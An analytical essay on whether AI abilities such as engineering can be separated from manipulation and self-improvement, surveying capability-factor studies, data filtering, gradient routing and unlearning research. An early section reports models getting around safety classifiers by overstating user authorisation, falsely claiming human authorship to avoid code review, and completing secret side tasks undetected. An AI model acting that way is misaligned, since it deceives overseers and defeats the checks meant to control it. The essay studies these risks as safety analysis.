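Restricting use leaves the ability in place, so safety depends on the restrictions working. Anthropic gave 61 malicious programming requests to Mythos 5.1, ten times each, without the additional classifiers that protect the public version. The model refused 90.3 per cent of the time. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 85.7 per cent of the time. The classifiers are meant to catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical "jailbreak", a way of getting past them, but anyone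 who found one could use the model's full ability.

Someone who stole a model's weights would not need a jailbreak to misuse it. In the June system card, Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority. Competitors can also copy abilities by distillation, sometimes through thousands of fake accounts, and then release the copy without adequate safeguards. In either case, the developer loses the ability to withdraw access, which was one of the attractions of restricting use.

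Access tiers also don't stop the system itself from misusing its abilities, because they only restrict the people who use it. Developers have to rely on training and monitoring for that. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably and that it can stop activity that may be unauthorised.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. In an earlier case, closer to the worry about reviewers, Mythos 5 tried to avoid a second review of its code by claiming that a human had written it. The deception was too crude to count as skilled manipulation, but the model treated a reviewer as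 an obstacle, as Yudkowsky's planning argument predicts.

Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at completing secret side tasks without detection. Campus Technology reports that Astra is better aligned overall but harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions.

### Gwern's competitive argument

There are two objections to responding to these weaknesses by building a less capable system in the first place. Shah doubted that an AI confined to science would be useful enough. The other objection is that even a useful one will lose to rivals without such limits, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, makes the fullest version of this argument.

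Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a "tool" works out which action would score best and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, whereas an "agent" takes the action itself. Karnofsky thought that tools could be extraordinarily useful and much safer. Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools at both acting and thinking.

The argument about acting starts with speed. If people take up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can therefore become at most twice as fast. The person also contributes less as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders.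 By about 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. A medical trial whose results are checked as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. An AI that designs airframes and picks its own wind tunnel tests can concentrate on the shapes whose performance is most uncertain, while one given a fixed set of results may learn little from most of them.

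An AI can use the same skill at choosing to improve itself. It can decide which examples to train on, how much to adjust its parameters at each step, how long to think about a problem and how to structure its network. Gwern expects systems that make these choices well to become more intelligent than systems that can't make them.

He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, assuming the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, which makes it as good as a tool, and it does better when acting helps.

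Gwern was criticizing proposals for AI that cannot act, which is different from AI that cannot manipulate people or improve AI. His argument about speed gives companies a reason to remove human reviewers, regardless of what the system knows about them. A system that knows only about wings can still benefit from choosing its experiments. But his argument about improvement applies directly to any developer who wants a system to be weak at improving AI, because better learning is valuable in every field. People or a separate AI could do the tuning, as in Drexler's plan, but people would be slower and a separate AI would still have the ability the developer wanted to avoid.

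Gwern gives much less reason to think that an engineering system needs to manipulate. The pressure to manipulate is strongest where a client's opinion decides who wins. If two companies offer a city rival transit plans, the one whose AI understands the councillors may win the contract even if its network is worse.

### Whether limited systems must lose

Gwern's proof leaves out the cost of abilities that a task doesn't need. If specialist systems are better or cheaper, as Goldfeder and colleagues and Microsoft's Farhadi expect, a company that wants better batteries may buy the limited system for that reason alone.

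There is also some evidence of how much safeguards reduce a general model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, the public version, scored 55.8 per cent with its safeguards on, against 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 still beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 52.3 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 37.3 per cent. A developer with a lead can evidently accept a loss of about five points, which would be harder for one that was only level with its rivals.

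Developers have also held back models despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In both cases OpenAI gave up sales, at least for a time, but kept the ability. Making a model deliberately weak at manipulation or AI research might instead require a developer to build one that is permanently worse at something customers would pay for.

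### Changing the incentives by law

If competition puts limited systems at a disadvantage, governments could make unlimited ones illegal or expensive. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes doing this for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks systems with one or two of these properties can be valuable tools, but systems with all three could replace people and escape their control.

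Aguirre would cap the computation used to train a system at 10²⁷ operations and the computation used to run it at 10²⁰ operations per second. Below the caps, developers of systems with all three properties would need official approval and would be liable for harm even without proof of negligence. Narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules, which would give companies a financial reason to build them. Governments would check compliance by requiring developers to account for their computing power, using security features built into AI chips to help.

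Under these rules, a superhuman airframe designer that only answered its users' requests could be legal. But a general adviser that understood people extremely well could be legal too, as long as it wasn't highly autonomous. Aguirre's proposal limits a manipulative system's autonomy more than its skill at manipulation.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, goes further on self-improvement. It proposes a twenty-year ban on developing superintelligence, as well as bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems and on systems that can break out of their environment. It would also limit how generally capable a system could be. A national regulator would license developers and large computing facilities, using computing power as one measure of a system's likely capability, and an international treaty would extend the rules to other countries.

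The airframe designer might be acceptable under this plan if it were narrow enough. The training chip is a harder case because a regulator would have to decide whether an AI has improved another AI when it designs a faster chip that people then use to train a better model.

Both plans rely heavily on computing power because governments can measure it. Large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But regulators can't tell from the size of a run what the model learned, and a system trained on airflow could use as much computing power as one trained on human conversation. A regulator that wanted to ban a superhuman AI engineer only if it could also manipulate people would need a test that clearly showed whether it could. Anthropic's latest test for manipulation did not give a clear answer.

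## Whether abilities rise together

A regulator without a clear test for manipulation might try to infer an AI's skill at it from its other skills. That works only if AI systems that are good at one thing are reliably good at the rest, a pattern that would also make it harder to build a superhuman engineer that manipulates poorly. Researchers have looked for this pattern in language models, mostly with statistical methods that psychologists developed for people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this.

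### How to extract a common factor

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers rescale each score to the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) the model is above or below average. They calculate how closely each pair of columns is correlated, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. If the correlations are high, this sum captures most of the differences between models, and researchers treat it as an estimate of a common factor.

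Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models and five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and advanced science. After rescaling, each test contributes one unit of variance, for a total of five. The best weighted sum of the scores accounted for 4.5 units, or 90 per cent, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people.

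Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, assumes that part of each score is peculiar to the test:

*score = loading × common factor + part specific to the test*

The loading is how many standard deviations the score tends to rise when the common factor rises by one standard deviation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis omits the part of the score specific to each test. The method may therefore count errors caused by a test's confusing instructions as differences in ability.

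Suppose persuasion has a loading of 0.8 on the common factor, and a developer's next model is 3 standard deviations higher on that factor. Persuasion should then rise by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations. To keep persuasion at its current level, the developer needs something that lowers it by 2.4 standard deviations without lowering other abilities.

Hardly any existing models would be like that. A loading of 0.8 means that the common factor explains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance in persuasion. The specific part explains the other 36 per cent, so its standard deviation is √0.36 = 0.6, and a push of 2.4 is four standard deviations.

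The calculation assumes that the next model follows the same pattern as earlier ones, but a system trained only on airflow would not. The 3 standard deviations are also hard to interpret, because equal steps on a capability index may not be equal increases in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares these indices to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

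### What researchers have found

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests. Three principal components explained about 97 per cent of the variance in scores. The first was roughly an average of all eight tests, and the two smaller ones emphasised reasoning and programming. Within a family, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the first component by about the same amount.

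Other researchers have found a dominant factor in larger samples. Ilić and Gignac reported one in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reported one, on which every test had a loading above 0.76. Kearns used the largest sample, 4,395 openly available models tested on 19 difficult reasoning tasks.

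Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has done the most to turn this pattern into a single measure. Its difficulty was that most models have not taken most tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D* on the same scale:

*score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))*

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit higher should score about 73 per cent, and a model two units higher about 88 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 179 models and 38 tests. On tests with more than 25 scores, the single capability number for each model explained 71 per cent of the variance on average.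 The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index now combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also applied principal component analysis to the index's data on tests created since 2023. The first component captured only about half the variance, but its weights were all positive.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
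|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tasks share |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a few similar tests usually produce a higher figure than a large, mixed set. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70 per cent of the variance to one factor, but finds up to three that are larger than random data would produce. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicts as a sign that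 the tests do not yet cover a wide enough range of abilities.

Neither Ruan and colleagues' eight tests nor Kearns's nineteen tasks measure persuasion, and the closest task in either set is recognising sarcasm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The 0.8 in the example could therefore be far too high or too low.

There is slightly more evidence about AI research. In Epoch AI's general component, the highest weight for any test is 0.30. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a weight of 0.26, and CadEval, which tests computer-aided design, has a weight of 0.24. Models that are better at designing objects therefore tend to be better at this small part of AI research.

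### Why models improve at everything at once

Taller children in a primary school are usually better readers because they are older, even though height itself doesn't help them read. Abilities in language models may rise together for a similar reason. A bigger model usually learns from more text about chemistry, programming and bargaining, so its scores in all three can rise even if none of these skills helps with the others.

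Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different tests. The correlation was nearly as high for tests in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that training computation and release date strongly influence these figures. For example, a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

Researchers can partly remove such influences. Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed what was left over, which reduced the first component's share from 90 to 77 per cent. Kearns did something similar with the number of parameters, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Date and size therefore each explain only part of the pattern. Neither calculation removes both influences at once or isolates the effect of the amount of training data.

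Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In a new statistical model that accounts for size, the factor splits into two, which explain 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But this model also assumes a different curve between ability and scores. When Kearns changed only the curve, the factor split almost identically, into 41 and 37 per cent, so the split is little evidence that the factor stands in for size.

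Krakauer looked for trade-offs beneath the common factor by subtracting the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten pairs of tests were then negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. Most of this is a result of the arithmetic, not evidence that extra skill in one area brings weakness in another. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model above its own average on one test must be below it on others, which forces the average correlation to about −¼ for any set of models. The positive correlations that remain, between advanced science and competition mathematics and between school arithmetic and short programs, are more informative. Nothing here suggests that better engineering would by itself weaken persuasion.

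A common factor may also summarise abilities without causing them. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at all of them because customers want broad improvement and developers pay for it. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one a developer could keep an ability low by not funding work on it.

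### Training one skill and testing the others

Experiments can distinguish these possibilities better than correlations can. If researchers train a model only on mathematics and it also improves at programming, the training must have caused the improvement.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. The training method seemed to matter more than the model's size or design, so they tested this with a controlled comparison.

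The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and the other by supervised tuning, which means imitating worked examples, in this case written by a larger model. The researchers kept only the examples that reached the right answer.

| Skill (test) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised tuning |
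|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, science and planning. The copy that learned by reinforcement also improved at programming and did not get worse on any of the twelve tests. The copy that imitated worked examples became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

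Huan and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' internal representations. Reinforcement learning had changed these less than supervised tuning had, perhaps because the model was learning from its own attempts. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used logical connecting words such as "but" and "so", while supervised tuning changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

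This is a problem for a developer who hopes to get a model that is good only at engineering by training a general model only on engineering. Reinforcement learning suits engineering well because a simulator or a set of tests can supply the reward, but it is also the method whose gains spread to other skills. Supervised tuning did weaken some skills, but nobody chose which ones. A model that no longer follows instructions is of little use as an engineer, and losing that skill doesn't assure us that the model is weak at manipulation.

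The jump in planning seems to support Yudkowsky's view that the same search works on wings and councillors, but part of it may be superficial. The original model had not yet learned to follow instructions reliably, so it may have lost marks by giving answers in the wrong format. Training on mathematics may also have taught the model to use knowledge it already had from reading a great deal of human text before the experiment. A specialist that had never read such text would have much less to draw on.

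None of the twelve tests measured persuasion, and some evidence suggests that reasoning helps models less with social tasks than with programming. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that neither making models larger nor strengthening their reasoning by standard methods reliably improves their strategic behaviour towards others. *PerSo* (2026) tested models on real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Reasoning before answering helped some models infer emotions, but did little to improve judgements of beliefs, intentions or persuasiveness. However, these results do not show that training a model on engineering would leave its social skills unchanged, because months of training could have different effects from reasoning before an answer.

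### Skills that are hard to check

Some people expect an AI's abilities to develop unevenly without any deliberate effort. In the LessWrong post *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Knight Lee (2024) argues that developers can train an AI well only on tasks whose results they can evaluate. They can test a design quickly, but to find out whether a long-term strategy was wise, they would have to let the AI make a decision and wait years to see whether its goals had advanced.

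Lee adds that human abilities have the opposite bias, because evolution selected people for good judgement but hardly at all for technical skill, as Ngo also argued about science. Once somebody had invented the spear, everybody else could copy it. Lee compares engineering to mental arithmetic. The brain may have as much computing power as a very large computer, yet most people cannot add two seven-digit numbers in their heads. If people are nearly as inefficient at engineering, an AI could overtake them at it long before it did so at strategy.

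Seth Herd replied that people acquire wisdom mainly from stories about other people's successes and failures, rather than by waiting to see how their own strategies turn out. An AI can read far more of these stories, and it can make up for weak intuition by thinking longer. Lee agreed that people learn from others, but argued that the stories are a biased sample, because people repeat surprising ones and leave out details that embarrass them. Learning from them takes good judgement, and Lee thought the benefit would level off. He still saw no strong reason to expect an AI to surpass people at engineering and at strategy at exactly the same time.

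Lee's argument is plausible for plans that take years, but manipulation is often quicker. A company can find out within minutes whether a message made somebody click, buy or donate, and can reward a model for it. Slow feedback might therefore leave an AI poor at managing a city council through a ten-year transit project, but very good at persuading one councillor in an afternoon.

The argument is even less reassuring about self-improvement. Much AI research consists of changing a training method and measuring the result, which developers can do quickly on small models. They can also simulate a training chip before making it. If ease of checking determines which abilities grow first, skill at improving AI should grow alongside engineering. Lee warned of a version of this danger, in which an AI that was poor at strategy might build a second one that was much better at it. He also thought that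 a system able to engineer self-replicating machines might be able to take over the world with no more strategic skill than a chatbot has.

A related argument is that an AI could be an "idiot savant", because developers correct the flaws that affect its work and leave the others. Bobby Fischer was a brilliant chess player despite his conspiracy theories. Similarly, an engineering AI might stay very bad at dealing with people indefinitely, because developers would have no reason to fix it.

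The reply is that companies do have a reason, because they want AI that can negotiate, plan strategy, run large organisations and get people to do things. These skills have far more in common with manipulation than sound political beliefs have with chess. Supporters of the idiot savant argument can answer that specialists will still be best in each field, as they are among people, but an AI can be better at manipulation than the people who review its designs without being the best in the world. The argument works only for a developer who sells engineering and has decided not to sell skills like negotiation and strategy.

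### What uneven models show

Current models already have uneven abilities, partly by their developers' choice. In Epoch AI's analysis, the largest component after general capability combined strength at operating computers and carrying out long tasks with weakness at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. Some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

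Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The component was only borderline statistically significant. It also measures strengths relative to a model's general level, so a model can be markedly weak by this measure and still improve at everything.

For the same reason, a gap between two abilities may close quickly. In Krakauer's data, scores on competition mathematics rose by about 34 percentage points a year. At that rate, a model 20 points behind today's leader would reach the leader's current score in about seven months. The skills involved in persuasion are also uneven. In October 2026, the best model in *PerSo* slightly outperformed the best human participant at the behavioural task, but was still worse at inferring what people believed, intended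 and felt. A developer who found the same weakness in an engineering model could not assume that its successor would share it, unless something in the training was limiting that skill.

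## Whether an ability can be left out or removed

To limit a skill, developers can withhold text about it before training, control which parameters learn from that text during training, or try to erase what the model knows about it afterward. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on bodies of knowledge such as biology. They measure how much of the targeted knowledge disappears, what else the model loses, and how much further training would bring the knowledge back. The last measurement matters because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can train it further.

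### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material from a huge collection of text before training begins, whereas Drexler's knowledge metering adds approved lessons to an initially ignorant learner.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but little that would help anyone make a biological weapon. To work safely, they tested it with a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless topics. Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two words from a long list, such as "pathogen". The strict version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

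The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to chance on the harder version of the biological weapons test. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models given protections after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best of those protections, but made no difference to the filtered models.

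O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological weapons, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain. This brought no clear benefit, and the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

The main weakness of filtering was that the models could still use the missing facts when given them. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer to each question. Adding a second protection, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, largely prevented this, but both protections together failed when the researchers supplied the passages and also retrained the models.

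Filtering out whole documents is also wasteful. An article about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and the filter has to keep or discard the whole article. But models can learn even from short passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology, which is harder to separate from medicine than history is.

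A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. The researchers then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters in two ways. One let the model see the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank marker, which worked best. The largest model trained with the blank marker predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

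The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. They often answered questions about medicine with nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Filtering worked better as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few it finds with a search tool. Even at the sizes they tested, small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

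### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Another approach lets the model read the unwanted text but controls where it stores what it learns. Ordinary training can adjust any parameter after each piece of text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that lets developers choose which parameters each piece can adjust. The researchers trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, directed what it learned from stories about trees and forests towards some extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons.

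The method can work even if developers label only some of the relevant text. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues directed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal signals. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same position, although nobody had labelled them. The researchers call this "absorption", meaning that once part of a network specialises in a subject, related material tends to end up there too.

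In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method by reserving a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as part of that subject can adjust only the reserved parameters. For some of the other text, the training procedure switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text can adjust any parameter. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

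The researchers first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from fewer than one million tokens. If they had instead filtered the training data and missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Larger models leaked less Spanish into their other parameters, though even the largest in this comparison was tiny.

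They next removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. This slightly reduced the model's general knowledge, about as much as training it with 5 per cent less computation would have. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with a model that had nothing removed.

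| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to deleted parameters | 92 million tokens |

Confinement was therefore as hard to reverse as the strict filter, and it preserved more of the related subjects. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because such small models cannot do much else. They also expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when somebody supplies the missing facts in a prompt.

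This way, a single training run produces two models, one with the unwanted knowledge and one without it. This could be useful to a company such as Anthropic, which had several researchers work on the method. If Anthropic used confinement, its public product, Fable 5.1, could really lack an ability that Mythos 5.1 had.

### Unlearning and distillation

Unlearning, which changes a model after training, would be more convenient because developers could apply it to models they already have. For example, they might train a model to be uncertain about a subject or to scramble its internal representation of it. But unlearning usually hides knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of such tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

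*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean. The researchers also trained a model on English alone, then tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. The tuned model now behaved as if it had never learned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the tuned one learned it much faster.

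They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the English-only model. It behaved the same way as the other two but learned Korean slowly, like the model it was imitating. The tuned model's parameters must therefore have kept something useful for learning Korean that did not show in its outputs.

Developers can combine unlearning with distillation. They first use unlearning to suppress the unwanted skill, then train a fresh network to imitate the resulting model. The fresh network learns only from that model's outputs, which no longer display the skill. Lee and colleagues tried this with Korean and with arithmetic, where they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The fresh networks were much harder to retrain in the removed skills, and some resisted almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

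Distillation works better when the unlearning step before it removes the unwanted ability and preserves the others. One unlearning method left the arithmetic model with 80 per cent accuracy at addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent at multiplication and division. Another left it with 62 per cent and 6.8 per cent respectively, and the network distilled from that model was less resistant to retraining.

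Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by imitation:

*damaged parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + αβ × random numbers*

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the random numbers. If α is 0, the model keeps all its parameters, along with any abilities hidden in them. Values closer to 1 destroy more of what it has learned, so the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as perfect filtering did, with 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. The developers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

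### Training a narrow model from the start

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, looked for circumstances in which training a model only on the skills its makers want would fail. They suspected that some skills depend on simpler ones, which a model trained too narrowly might never learn.

They tested this with strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to decide whether a different set of four positions held an odd or even number of ones. The hard task was to decide this for all sixteen positions together. A network that can do the simple tasks has a shortcut, because it can find the four answers and combine them.

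The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple tasks and the hard one, and 27 of them learned the hard task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it. Networks with two hidden layers learned the hard task faster than those with one, as we would expect if the first layer solved the simple tasks and the second combined the answers.

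This is a serious warning for anyone planning a specialised engineering AI, but Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived". Changing a single digit always reverses the correct answer, so a network gets almost no credit for a partial solution. In airframe design, by contrast, a simulator can measure whether one wing is slightly better than another, which makes gradual learning easier. The researchers also point out that self-driving cars do not have to train on a broad collection of text.

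The broader training that helped covered only parts of the hard task. By analogy, an AI might have to learn geometry, mechanics and programming before it could design a good airframe, but the experiment gives no reason to think it must also learn to flatter. It is less clear which simpler skills transit planning depends on, and some may involve predicting people.

If some narrow skills do need broad training, developers could train a broad model and then remove the skills they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks and deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first family. With a little retraining, the networks could often still do some of the second. The two families overlapped more in some networks than in others, even when the networks differed only in their random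 starting parameters.

The researchers had more success when they trained the networks further before removing neurons. This training used only the wanted tasks and a penalty that encouraged the networks to use fewer neurons. In the network they examined most closely, the ability to do the second family of tasks did not return, no matter how many neurons they removed.

They also cut down Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B to make it specialise in the programming language Python. Cutting it down and retraining it took less data than training a new model of the same size, whether from scratch or by distillation. But after retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. The researchers could not find a distinct set of neurons for Python. They also did not test what else the smaller models could still do, so we can't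 tell from these results whether the models lost other skills.

Ordinary training therefore seems to mix skills together, but developers can discourage this. The reserved parameters in *Beyond Data Filtering* kept Spanish and biology mostly separate because the researchers imposed this from the beginning. A developer who wants a removable skill should probably plan for it before training.

Michaud and colleagues end unsure whether a general model's intelligence comes from many circuits for particular tasks or from one unified algorithm. If it comes from many circuits, developers should in principle be able to transfer the useful ones to a specialist model. If it comes from one algorithm, it could be difficult to build a narrow system that is as strong as a general one. Yudkowsky's remark that people have no "Car Design Cortex" fits the second possibility. The experiments with strings and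 Python are too limited to show which is right.

### Inferring what the data leave out

Even a perfect filter removes only what a text explicitly states. If developers delete every mention of an alloy's melting point but keep hundreds of reports of parts that failed at various temperatures, a model might work out the melting point from those reports. Yudkowsky's story about the alien message depicts an extreme form of this ability, and language models have a modest version of it.

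*Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that models can learn information that is only implicit in the data they are tuned on, spread over many examples. In five kinds of task, the tuned models could state the hidden information and use it in new situations without first writing out any reasoning. In some cases they succeeded where a model shown the same sort of examples in its prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

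*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests a related ability and shows that a model can use facts it learned early in training to make sense of examples it meets later. The paper also describes earlier findings that models can describe the behaviour their tuning is teaching them, and that they learn more from sources that have proved reliable than from unreliable ones.

These results weaken the case for filtering, but the researchers had planted the hints themselves, in concentrated form. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still did not reconstruct most of what the filter had removed, perhaps because they were too small or because the remaining text contained too few hints. An AI that was superhuman at engineering would be much better at inference, so its developer would have to rely on the hints being absent.

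### An attempt on a commercial model

All these experiments used models much weaker than the ones companies sell. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to reduce a commercial model's skill at cyber attacks. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had just restricted access to a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, because of that same skill. According to the launch announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" such abilities during training, meaning to reduce them more than the model's other abilities. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests.

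The finished model was less skilled at cyber attacks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so a comparison with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, is more informative. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes a large improvement in programming, and Anthropic reported that accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent. Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Anthropic's own tests in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the new model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's.

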